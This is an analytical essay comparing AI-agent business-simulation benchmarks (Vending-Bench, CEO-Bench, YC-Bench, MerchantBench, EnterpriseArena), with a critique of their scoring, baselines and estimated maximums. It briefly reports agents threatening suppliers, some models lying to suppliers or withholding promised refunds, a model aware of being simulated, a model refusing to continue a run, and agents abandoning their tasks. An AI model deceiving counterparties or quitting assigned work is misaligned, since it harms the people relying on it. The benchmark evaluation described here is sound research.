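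Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery had arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It threatened him with legal action every day, and cut the notice it gave him from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them properly, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and spent hundreds of messages on complaints and stories about itself, then noticed the date on an old email and started selling again.

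These runs show why the share of errors that are fatal matters so much in long tasks. Misreading a delivery date does little harm if the agent checks again, but here it was fatal because the agent based a long series of actions on it. Backlund and Petersson also removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, but this did not prevent stagnation. The model sold no more and appeared to get stuck waiting for the next day.

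### Whether a full memory was to blame

Backlund and Petersson concluded that the growing amount of text in a model's context window could not by itself explain the decline. Across nine models, the average day on which a model's sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day on which its 30,000 tokens of history filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

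However, the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days although its memory took 111 days to fill. Its average and worst scores are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. That doesn't prove that full memory makes models stop selling, because a model that does more each day will both fill its memory and reach the 2,000-message limit sooner. Nine averages are also too few to tell whether it does.

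Once the context window is full, the agent's input stops growing, so a breakdown weeks later is hard to attribute to growing input. But the agent also starts to lose its oldest text at that point, and seven of the nine models stopped selling only afterward, so forgetting remains a possible cause.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. It did worse with more history, though one would expect it to do better if forgetting were the main problem. The model was weak and each setting had only five runs, but the result fits the transcripts, where the agents typically remembered the delivery date and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

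### A full year and dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but the run now lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The business is also harder to run because some suppliers charge absurd prices or advertise one deal and deliver another, shipments arrive late or not at all, and customers ask for refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

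The scoring is also simpler. Epoch AI describes the main score as the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Unsold stock no longer counts, so a good agent has to sell off its stock before the year ends. The fixed length also makes scores easier to compare, because in the first version a model that used more messages per day had fewer days to sell.

The best score has roughly doubled since the test appeared. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at first with $5,478, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists what appears to be GPT-5.5 in third place among 35 models in April, with $7,524. Claude Opus 4.7 took the lead in the spring and still held it on 9 June, so its score must lie between $8,018 and $11,182, the record Claude Opus 5 set in July.

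The $11,182 seems to be Opus 5's average over five runs with no rival agents. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site relaying a report by RuntimeWire, gives that average as $11,181.87. It lists separate results for a contest with rival agents, which used a version of the test called Vending-Bench Arena. Opus 5 came second in that contest with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Two other press reports seem to have merged the two experiments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) links the $11,182 to a year of "competitive vending machine operation". Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives it as Opus 5's average balance after a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

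TechFeed's version is more believable, because an average over five runs is how Andon Labs scores the single-company test, and Opus 5 could hardly have had the highest balance in a contest it lost. The record therefore comes from running a business without competitors. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, have no widely reported score on the test.

Newer models don't always earn more in the simulation. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both earned less than the older Claude Opus 4.7. Yet Fable 5 had the best result of any model on Blueprint-Bench, another Andon Labs test, so performance at running a simulated business can get worse while other abilities improve.

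### Where the $63,000 comes from

Andon Labs estimates that good play would earn about $63,000 in the year, and Opus 5's balance is about 18% of that. Epoch AI describes the figure as an estimate of what a strong human strategy could reach, but then concludes that the top models "capture only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". That wording suggests that skilled humans have earned this much in the game, but the $63,000 is a calculation.

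In its 2025 description of Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs explains how it made the estimate. It took the most profitable product that the models had found in early runs, a family-size bag of Doritos. It assumed that a good player could negotiate the supplier's price down by half and would need about two months of sales data to find the best way to fill the machine. The machine would then earn $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, a total of $62,212, which is slightly below the rounded figure.

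Opus 5's profit averaged about $29 a day. The estimate is seven times as high, and it rests on assumptions that reinforce each other. If a bag sells for $8 and normally costs $4, for example, halving the wholesale price raises the profit per bag from $4 to $6, so the discount alone adds 50% to earnings.

Andon Labs considers its assumptions conservative, and at least the discount is plausible. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 gets suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepts. But Opus 4.7 still finished far below $63,000, so if the prices are comparable, most of the gap must come from the choice of products and the amount sold. Either the models are poor at choosing and selling products or the estimate is too high, and we can't tell which from the final balances.

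People could play the same game for comparison. The human in the first study took five hours to play 67 days, so a full year would take about 27 hours at that pace. Hiring several experienced shopkeepers to play a year each would cost a small fraction of what METR would have to pay people to attempt a 2,000-hour task. Until someone runs that trial, the $63,000 is evidence that there is probably room for improvement, but not that people are better than the agents. The only person whose result Andon Labs published was a beginner playing the easier first version, who earned less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on average.

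### Why more reasoning made Opus 4.8 worse

A setting called effort controls how much reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Opus 4.8 did so badly at the highest setting, "Max", that Andon Labs ran it again at "High". It earned much more at this lower setting, though still less than Opus 4.7.

Andon Labs offers a hypothesis about memory. At Max, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as it did at High. The extra text filled the context window faster, so the harness compacted the history more than twice as often, losing details each time. If this is right, reasoning longer about a current decision can make an agent forget details of earlier ones.

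Some of the evidence fits. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". An agent with several versions of its plan has to work out which one is current, and it may have forgotten why it wrote the others.

Memory probably doesn't fully explain Opus 4.8's results, because Opus 4.7 at Max wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.8 at High and still earned more. Opus 4.8 also made mistakes that look like poor judgement. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a supplier's "membership", more than Opus 4.6's average year-end bank balance. Opus 4.8 also often left the machine mostly empty. Forgetting a previous fraud might make the next one easier to fall for, but nobody has shown that this happened.

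The price of tokens is another possible explanation. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test, the instructions set a context limit of 69,000 tokens and a price of $100 for every million tokens the agent writes. For example, an agent that wrote 5 million tokens at High and 25 million at Max would pay $2,000 more at Max, even if it made the same decisions. Andon Labs' post does not separate this cost from the effect of compaction.

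The pattern also doesn't hold clearly for other models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5's results at different effort settings are all in roughly the same range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model first listed "max effort" as its best setting on the test, but Anthropic corrected this to "high effort" two days later. The corrected result points in the same direction as the Opus 4.8 result, but the difference between the settings seems to have been small.

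A better test would change the size of the context window and keep the effort setting the same. If Opus 4.8 at Max earned much more with a window five times as large, memory would be the likely cause. This matters for running a large company because an agent in charge of one would go through many more compactions.

### What one vending machine can measure

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of business, but most feedback arrives the next morning. If the agent sets a price too high, it can see the effect in the sales list within days. Demand changes with the seasons and the weather, but the formula behind it stays the same, so what the agent learns in March still applies in September. In the single-company version, no rival cuts its prices in response to the agent's. The closest thing to staff is the helper, which never tries to change the agent's mind. The simulation has no equivalent of Huang's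 bet on CUDA, which lost money for years before it paid off.

Another weakness is that a language model writes the suppliers' replies. It may give a discount to an agent that promises large orders but never intends to place them, whereas a real wholesaler has costs to cover and remembers which customers kept their word. Andon Labs acknowledges that a clever enough agent might talk these suppliers into giving goods away. A high balance can therefore reflect skill at persuading another language model. Some of the better-scoring models also lied to suppliers or withheld refunds they had promised. Andon Labs adds that Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, so it might take different risks with real money.

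The average also doesn't show the gap between good runs and disastrous ones, which was the most worrying result in the first version. An average of $8,000 could come from five runs near $8,000, or from four runs of $10,000 and one that ended with nothing. For an owner with only one business, the failure rate matters more than the average, and even five good runs are weak evidence that it is low. An agent that ruins the business 45% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through five runs without a failure.

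The final balance also reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer simulation of vending at several scales, makes this point. It would help to compare agents with a rule-based baseline, a fixed policy that runs in the same simulation without a language model. The policy might reorder each product when half of the stock has gone and never change its prices. Backlund and Petersson did not include such a baseline. If it earned $10,000 in Vending-Bench 2, Opus 5's record would mostly show that the agent had avoided ruining an easy business, but if it earned $1,000, the record would be good evidence of commercial skill.

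## A simulated software start-up run for 500 days

CEO-Bench includes the rule-based baseline that Vending-Bench lacks, and in the current version of the test the baseline earns more than any agent. Haozhe Chen, Karthik Narasimhan and Zhuang Liu (2026) of Princeton University describe the test in *CEO-BENCH*. An agent runs an imaginary software company for 500 days while its customers' tastes, the products they compare it with and the economy all change. Chen and colleagues published a first version in June and a revised one on 22 July, with very different results. (Another paper's CEO-Bench, about reallocating a company's resources, is a separate test.)

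### The company

The company, NovaMind, sells subscriptions to a software product. It starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash at the end, and if the balance falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent gets one turn per simulated week and can take any number of steps in it. Its 34 tools let it set prices and usage limits, advertise to a chosen group of customers on a chosen channel, pay for product development, rent server capacity and fund customer support. It can also start research projects, post on a simulated social network and negotiate with business customers. The company's records fill 19 database tables, including subscriptions, payments and support tickets. The agent works by writing short Python programs, so it can find every customer who pays more than the average and offer each one a different discount in a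 single step.

Chen and colleagues wrote a simple harness for the test. At the start of each simulated week, about 71 times in a full run, it clears the agent's history and leaves only the instructions and a memory file. If the agent hasn't written something down, it has to work it out again from the database.

The simulator divides customers into 26 groups of individuals and businesses, some of which the agent can find only by paying for market research. Each customer has a private budget and minimum quality, and the minimum rises with the price. On a billing day, the customer picks the plan that exceeds this minimum by the most, or cancels if no plan reaches it. Product quality is a single number that rises with development spending, with diminishing returns. Outages, slow support and in-product advertisements lower the quality that customers perceive.

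Fixed formulas determine almost everything that happens in the simulation. Chen and colleagues chose this design so that an agent could not profit by making empty promises, as it might with the suppliers in Vending-Bench.

The agent never sees how satisfied its customers are, what they are willing to pay or what quality they expect. It has to infer these from cancellations, complaints and support tickets. It cannot predict how long a research project will take or how much it will gain from it, and it receives figures about the economy late. Customers' preferences drift, so a price that suited a group in the first month may not suit it in the tenth.

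The simulation represents rivals only as events that raise the quality customers expect, so they have no prices or bank balances of their own. The size of each event is partly random and tends to grow during the run. Broad improvements to the agent's product can make an event larger, because rivals copy between 20% and 50% of the improvement they have not yet matched. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder to copy. In a related test, CEO Arena, agents compete in the same market.

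### How an advertising push pays off

Every simulated day, the company's cash changes according to an equation with a dozen or so terms. In simplified form it is:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscriptions + in-product ads − running costs − product spending − cost of finding customers

Running costs cover servers, computing and support. Product spending covers development and research projects, and the cost of finding customers covers advertising and market research. A second equation determines how many potential customers appear in each group:

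new prospects = reputation × market conditions × (advertising × channel yield + referrals)

Market conditions include the season, the state of the economy and how much of the group has already signed up. The channel yield is the number of prospects a given amount of advertising brings in. It differs for every combination of channel and group, and the agent has to find it out.

Suppose NovaMind spends $10,000 a day for a week on advertising to one group, and 2,000 people subscribe at $25 a month. The company has spent $70,000 before the results are clear. The new customers' first monthly payments total $50,000, which is $20,000 less than the advertising cost. Even ignoring the cost of serving these customers, the campaign makes a profit after the second month only if more than 40% of them pay again.

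The new customers also use the servers. If demand exceeds the capacity the company has rented, quality falls for all customers, and outages become more likely. More customers then need support, and those who wait for it become less satisfied. The simulator blends each day's experience with the days before, so a bad week still hurts satisfaction after the servers have recovered. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, which reduces the return on all later advertising, and the damage can spread to related groups. If rivals raise expectations just before the second payment, many of the 2,000 may cancel, which damages the reputation further.

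An agent that reviewed the push after two weeks would mostly see its cost. After ten weeks it could see whether the push had made money, but it would have trouble telling whether the channel, the price, the servers or the rivals were responsible. Nvidia's bet on CUDA was also hard to judge because decisions affected one another and feedback came late, although the wait there was a decade instead of weeks or months.

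In the June version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saw its cash fall from $1 million to about $430,000 by day 30 of its best run as it spent on customers, development and servers, but it finished with $21.3 million. If it had cut spending as soon as its cash fell, it would probably have missed most of that money. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the same model's average balance in Vending-Bench 2, which rises fairly steadily once the agent has found workable products and suppliers.

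### The July results

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models in July. Even in their best runs, 13 of them ended with less than the $1 million they started with. The table shows the other three and the baseline.

| Player | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | (not comparable) |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
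| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |

Comparing only their best runs makes the top two models look closer than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs, so on this evidence bankruptcy was its most likely outcome. Its average is about $3.8 million if a bankrupt company counts as zero. On the same basis, Fable 5's average is between $4.2 million, if its other surviving run earned nothing, and $8.4 million, if that run matched its best.

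Three runs are very little evidence, though. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for its true bankruptcy rate. All the runs used the same seed, so they show how the models did in only one market. More runs would be affordable. In June, the best runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each cost a little over $200 in model usage fees, so 30 runs would cost about $6,000 per model.

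All 16 models date from July or earlier, so GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 are missing. A newer model may already be able to beat the baseline, since it would need to earn only 25% more than Fable 5 did in its best run.

### Why the June figures were higher

The June results reached a wider audience and were higher than July's for the three leading models. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* (2026) reported best runs of $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. All three beat the baseline. In July, Fable 5's best run was 73% lower and Opus 4.8's was 91% lower, while GPT-5.5 was no longer among the models that finished above $1 million.

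Fable 5's June figure of $47.15 million was doubtful from the start. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's project page, *CEO-Bench* (2026), notes that one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests that Fable 5 refused, so the figure was the work of two models.

Opus 4.8 also did much worse in July, and refusals don't explain why. It survived all three June runs but went bankrupt in one of its July runs, so Chen and colleagues must have run it again rather than just corrected a score. Luck could explain part of the fall. If nothing else had changed, each model would have had an even chance of doing worse the second time, and all three would have done so about one time in eight. But falls of 73% and 91% are large, even for a test in which the same model can make millions or go bankrupt.

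The baseline is $15.76 million in both versions, which suggests that the change was to something only the agents use. A change that made the whole market harder would have lowered the baseline too, unless nobody reran it.

Usage limits are one possible explanation. Chen and colleagues describe the effect of a limit that is too low in two ways. Their formula subtracts a penalty from quality, up to a fixed maximum, but elsewhere they write that a shortage scales down all of the quality a customer experiences. Under the first rule, an agent might cut the limit to almost nothing, save most of the computing cost and still keep some paying customers. Under the second, those customers would have almost no reason to stay. If the simulator moved from the first rule to the second between June and July, agents would have lost a profitable strategy, while the baseline's results might not have changed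 because it keeps its limits fixed. This explanation fits the figures, but it is a guess, and checking it would require comparing the code of the two versions.

Whatever the cause, the June and July balances shouldn't appear in the same ranking. One model's fall from $27.8 million to $2.4 million also shows that a single simulation result is weak evidence of general business ability.

### Losing to a fixed rule

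The baseline follows a simple plan. It charges $12, $25 and $55 for its three subscriptions and never changes these prices. It concentrates on one group of customers, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and $200 a day on general improvements. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. It pays for support in proportion to the number of subscribers, and once a week it can adjust its server capacity by one level to suit recent use. If its cash falls to $100,000, it stops optional spending. It does no market research, doesn't negotiate with businesses and ignores complaints.

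Such a plan is risky because it spends about $7,000 a day. If no customers came, most of the starting money would be gone in roughly four months. The plan also continues for all 500 days, whatever happens to the market.

The baseline had two advantages over the agents, so its win with so little analysis is less damning than it looks. First, Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the baseline and reported the best. They combined two price lists, two choices of target group, three levels of spending and two cash limits, and ran every combination on seed 42, the seed the agents faced. Each agent had three attempts. If the 24 versions and an agent's three runs were equally good on average and differed only by luck, the best of the 27 results would come from the baseline 89% of the time (24 ÷ 27). The real versions are not independent draws, so the true advantage is hard to calculate, but it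 could easily be larger than the gap between $12.63 million and $15.76 million.

The baseline also started with information that the agents had to discover. It always advertised on the channel that works best for its customers, because Chen and colleagues gave it the simulator's table of channel yields. They also wrote the simulator, so they would have known roughly which prices and spending levels were worth trying. A real founder has no such table and can't repeat the same 500 days 24 times before choosing a plan.

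The agents also had advantages over the baseline, because they could change their plans, look for new groups and sell to businesses. The baseline did not sell to businesses, which account for $4.76 billion of the $6.69 billion in revenue that Chen and colleagues estimate the whole market could yield. So its result does show that a strategy could be profitable without negotiation, research or a change of plan, and that no agent found one as good in 48 runs.

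This leaves two possible explanations for the agents' losses: they failed to discover important facts, such as the best channel, or they discovered enough but spoiled a good plan by changing it too often. An experiment could distinguish between these by giving agents the table of channel yields. If they still lost to the baseline, poor information about advertising would not be the main problem.

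A still better test would be to choose the best version of the rule on ten seeds, then run it and the agents on ten new ones. If the rule won again, a company in this kind of market would do better to follow a simple plan than to let one of these agents decide. If the rule went bankrupt in half of the new markets, its $15.76 million would mostly be a result of the search for the best version. Until somebody runs this test, the agents' loss to the baseline is good evidence that they missed an opportunity in one market, but weak evidence that a fixed rule is generally better.

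A company that does almost nothing would also be a useful baseline. It would show how much of the $1 million goes to unavoidable costs, and so how many of the 13 models that finished with less cash than they started with would have done better by doing almost nothing.

### The $2.2 billion estimate

Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company could finish with at most about $2.2 billion. Fable 5's best run reached 0.6% of that, and they conclude that the models have much room to improve.

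They calculated the figure by adding up the revenue from all 26 groups at the highest prices the groups would pay, a total of $6.69 billion. They then subtracted $2.16 billion in costs and multiplied the remainder by 0.49 to allow for slow sales, difficult negotiations and customers who leave because of unresolved problems. Using 0.25 instead would nearly halve the result.

Chen and colleagues warn that no one has shown that a company could carry out the plan behind the $2.2 billion figure, and the details suggest that it couldn't. The plan starts ten levels of research project on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million. NovaMind has $1 million, so paying for them then would bankrupt it. It would first have to earn the money, and by then it would have lost much of the time in which the investments pay off. The real maximum could be far lower and still far above what the agents earned.

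Like the $63,000 for Vending-Bench 2, this figure was calculated, not achieved by a person. Chen and colleagues report no human run, although they describe the agent as facing the same challenges as a human chief executive. At an hour per simulated week, a human run would take about 71 hours, which is long for an experiment but would cost much less than founding a company. The person would also need help with the database, or the test would partly measure programming skill.

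### What the better agents did differently

In the June version, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the weaker models, and the clearest difference was in how they used advertising. An agent that spread its money at random across the five channels would put 20% of it into the best one for each group. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 put in a larger share than the other models, most of which put in less than 20%. The models below 20% must have favoured the wrong channels, perhaps because they relied on general beliefs about advertising and didn't check which channels had brought in customers.

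Each week the agents also had to predict their cash four weeks ahead. Stronger models made smaller errors on average in the first month, and Opus 4.8 made the smallest. On day 77 of its best run, Opus 4.8 wrote a small simulation to forecast cash under four scenarios, from disastrous to optimistic. GPT-5.5 looked for patterns in its negotiations with businesses. On day 133 it found that it had lost 403 of its 413 prospects in one group after offering them its middle plan at an average of about $40.

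GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 spent almost 90% of their development money on improvements for particular groups, compared with 10% for Kimi K2.6 and 43% for the remaining models. Targeting particular groups is sensible because rivals copy broad improvements more easily than targeted ones. However, it doesn't require a sophisticated agent, since the baseline puts 97% of its development money into a single group.

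Two other comparisons are each based on a single word. Chen and colleagues judged how quickly an agent noticed a rival's improvement by when the word "competitor" first appeared in its files, and judged its planning by how often it wrote "if". The better models scored higher on both. But a model can react to a rival without writing "competitor", and one that writes longer notes will probably write "if" more often.

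In July, the stronger agents also stood out for revising their plans late in the run. This is partly because an agent that goes bankrupt on day 150 can't revise its plans on day 400. Claude Opus 4.7 is a better comparison because it survived all three of its June runs. It responded to most setbacks by cutting spending, and finished its best run with about $390,000. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 tried new prices, customers and levels of support as conditions changed, and earned more.

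Agents that kept revising their plans did better than agents that didn't, but in July the baseline, a rule that never revised anything, did better than all of them. This makes the benefit of revision harder to interpret. Revision may help mainly when the initial plan is poor. An agent that chose the right customers in the first week might gain more from sticking with them than from any later analysis.

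### Weaker rivals, 50 days and other harnesses

Chen and colleagues changed parts of the test to find out what makes it hard. When they let rivals copy a smaller share of the agent's improvements, the agents did better, and when they removed the rivals, the task became much easier. They take this as evidence that a changing market is a crucial part of the difficulty.

Removing rivals makes the market more stable, but it also lets the company keep its customers while spending less on quality, so even an agent that adapted perfectly would earn more without rivals. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues could keep the rivals just as strong but tell the agent in advance when they will improve. If agents then did well, their main difficulty would be noticing change and reacting to it.

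They also cut the run to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. In the June version, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models are weak even at pursuing a short-term goal. GPT-5.5's result shows that a profit was possible, at least in that version, but not that it was easy. In the calculation behind the $2.2 billion estimate, customers pay every 30 days, starting on day 30, so only one payment date falls within the 50 days. In its best long run, GPT-5.5 had lost more than half its money by day 30. A start-up that spends money to attract customers in its first month may be doing nothing wrong if it has not recovered that money by day 50.

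The baseline's balance after 50 days would help explain the models' losses over the same period. The baseline doesn't begin to advertise until day 20, so it would probably show a loss too. If it did, the models' losses would be largely due to how slowly the business recovers its costs. But the agents knew about the shorter deadline, and an agent that saw no way to recover an investment in time could have spent less.

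The choice of harness made a large difference in both versions. In June, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programmers, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex took fewer actions and did worse than they did in the simple harness that Chen and colleagues wrote. The same happened in July to Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions meant for software engineering are responsible, because an agent that treats each week as a programming task may stop when its code runs.

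Taking more turns doesn't guarantee a better result. In June, GLM 5.1 took about 52 turns per simulated week, more than any other model, and went bankrupt in all three runs, while Opus 4.8 took about 11 and never went bankrupt. The harnesses may also differ in what the agent can remember, which could matter more than the number of turns. Since changing the harness alone can reduce a model's earnings so much, a better harness might raise them above the baseline.

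### A company that closes on day 500

CEO-Bench scores only the cash left on the last day. In its best June run, Opus 4.8 cut its spending part-way through, lost all its customers and finished with $27.8 million. GPT-5.5 kept its customers throughout and finished with $21.3 million. Opus 4.8 therefore scored higher, but a buyer might well have paid more for GPT-5.5's company, which still had customers.

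An agent that knows when the simulation ends should stop investing as the date approaches, because later benefits don't add to its score. A chief executive who did the same would ruin the company for the next one, so the known end date matters for the claim that agents could direct a company for years. Chen and colleagues could reduce the problem by adding the estimated value of the remaining customers to the score, or by ending each run on a date the agent can't predict.

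The rule on bankruptcy is stricter than real life. To illustrate how an agent uses the database, Chen and colleagues show a company with a balance of −$33,970 and subscriptions worth $847,294 a month. The simulation treats such a company as bankrupt, but a real one could probably borrow against that income or find an investor. Chen and colleagues left out fundraising, security and legal compliance to keep down the cost of each run. Some of the bankruptcies may therefore be temporary cash shortages in businesses that could have survived, although founders do have to plan for such shortages.

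NovaMind also has no employees. When the agent pays for development, a formula raises the quality number, so the agent never has to deal with engineers who misunderstand the plan, object to it or resign. The agent can improve its existing product and sell it to the 26 customer groups, but it can't invent a new product. The simulator also fixes in advance which customers exist, so the agent can't create a new market the way Nvidia did with CUDA.

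## Other simulated companies, and whether the results agree

CEO-Bench tests agents in only one simulated market. Four other simulations put agents in charge of a contracting start-up, an online shop, a lender's finances and an amusement park. The agents fail in similar ways across the simulations, but the rankings of the models often conflict. Consistent rankings would have been some evidence of general business ability.

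### Staff, contracts and dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent $200,000 and a start-up with eight employees to run for one simulated year. The company earns money only by completing contracts for its six clients. The agent chooses the contracts and assigns employees to each one, and each employee works faster in some fields than in others. If they miss a deadline, the company pays 35% of the advertised fee as a penalty and loses some of the reputation it needs to get better-paid work.

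Each completed contract also raises the pay of everyone who worked on it by about 1%. After 100 contracts, an employee who worked on all of them would cost at least twice as much. To cover the growing payroll, the agent needs to work repeatedly for the same few clients, because a client's contracts take up to 50% less work as it comes to trust the company.

About a third of the clients are dishonest. They pay well, but once the agent accepts a contract, the amount of work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent has to learn from its own failures which clients do this. Its harness keeps only the last 20 turns of history, plus whatever the agent has written in its notes.

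He and colleagues ran 12 models on three seeds each. Five models finished with more than $200,000 on average, but only three finished far above that: Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Fourteen of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy.

According to the study's abstract, note-keeping is the strongest predictor of success. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between how often a model wrote notes and how much money it finished with is about 0.66, but it falls to about 0.3 without the top three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but lost about half its money. Agents also needed notes less than the study's design suggests, because they could look up their successes and failures with each client at any time.

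How the agents used their notes probably mattered more. Opus 4.6 identified the dishonest clients by about turn 25 and mostly avoided them afterwards, although in its worst run it accepted another contract from a client on its own blacklist. Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one contract at a time, then accepted four in the next turn. He et al. describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. However, every agent had instructions to run several contracts at once when possible, so Sonnet 4.6 was also following its instructions when it accepted the four.

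Gemini 3 Flash kept almost no notes. It repeated the same four commands every turn, took on 12 contracts from dishonest clients, failed all of them and still finished with $394,000 on average. A simple routine could therefore make a profit. The baseline that He and colleagues wrote is a poor test of this, because it always accepts the best-paid contract, and dishonest clients offer high pay. A rule that dropped any client after two failures would be a better comparison.

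GLM-5 earned nearly as much as Opus 4.6, and its runs cost $7.62 each in model usage fees, compared with $86 for Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5 earned the most simulated revenue per dollar of fees, but it went bankrupt in one of its three runs. For a real company with a million dollars at stake, avoiding bankruptcy would be worth much more than saving $80 in fees.

### Whether an agent keeps working

In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents run an online shop for a simulated year. The shop starts with 3,000 yuan (roughly $400), a third of it held as a deposit against fines, and can offer up to 50 products at a time. The agent chooses from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site owned by Alibaba. Demand for each product follows a year of real orders.

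The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop buys it from the supplier immediately but receives the customer's money only after delivery, sometimes a week later. A rush of orders can therefore use up its cash. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive late, and they lower the whole shop's rating, which reduces demand for everything it sells. Each product gains exposure for two weeks after the agent lists it, then slowly loses that exposure, so a shop that never changes its range loses sales.

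The agent gets a turn every 12 simulated hours, or 60 turns in 30 days. For every 30-day stretch of the year, Shi and colleagues calculated the share of turns in which the agent used at least one of the shop's tools. They used the lowest share as their measure of coherence over time. An agent that acted in 15 of the 60 turns during its quietest stretch would score 25%, however busy it was the rest of the year.

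Agents scored between 10.6% and 99.4%. This score shows when an agent stops working, but not whether its work is good. A rule-based baseline scored 100% because it checked the shop every day, yet it earned less than most of the agents. Across the 16 combinations of model and harness, the rank correlation between this score and final net assets is only about 0.36.

Shi and colleagues therefore also read the agents' records to see whether their decisions still served the goal. On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded that the shop could not recover and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 turns. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that customers of weak products would switch to the remaining products if the weak ones were removed, and cut its range from 47 products to three. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end date and stopped filling empty places in the shop with 83 days to go. It noticed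 the mistake only after the supposed last day had passed.

Another of their measures tests adaptation more directly by comparing the products an agent sells each month with its average range for the year. A shop that never changes its range scores zero, and one that sells fans in summer and hot-water bottles in winter scores higher. Across the 48 runs (eight models, two harnesses, three runs each), agents with higher scores tended to finish with more money.

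| Player | Average final net assets (yuan) | Average orders |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes harness | 59,460 | 1,929 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes harness | 52,930 | 3,251 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simple harness | 40,890 | 996 |
| Rule-based baseline | 24,480 | 1,605 |

Every combination made a profit on average, and ten of the 16 beat the baseline. But the three people, none of whom had run an online shop before, did far better. They made less profit per order than Qwen3.7-Max (about 23 yuan against 29) but sold nearly five times as much. The people and the model both kept almost all of the 50 places filled, so the difference must come mainly from their choice of products and prices. The people followed the seasons more closely and moved to more expensive goods as their cash grew.

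Three people are a small sample, but their average was 3.7 times that of the best agent. The order of the top two agents is much less certain. Qwen3.7-Max's runs varied so much that the standard error of its average is about 19,000 yuan, nearly three times its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The harness made a large difference for Qwen3.7-Max, which earned almost three times as much in Hermes as in the simple harness. Kimi K2.6 earned slightly less in Hermes.

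### A lender that needs cash before a recession

The longest of these simulations, EnterpriseArena, covers 132 months (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*). The agent is the chief financial officer of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

Each month the agent can close the books, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. Closing the books gives it accurate accounts but uses up that month's action. A request for money may fail, and if it succeeds, the cash takes one to six months to arrive. The economy follows real historical data with the dates removed, and it turns bad between about month 40 and month 60. A company that hasn't raised enough money by then usually fails.

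Han and colleagues report that only 16% of runs survived all 132 months. That matches the total for ten of the 11 models, eight of 50 runs, so it appears to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs. The average across all 11 models is 19%. Five models never survived. One of them, GPT-5.4, did nothing in 99.1% of months and ran out of money after 43 months on average. Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until its cash was almost gone.

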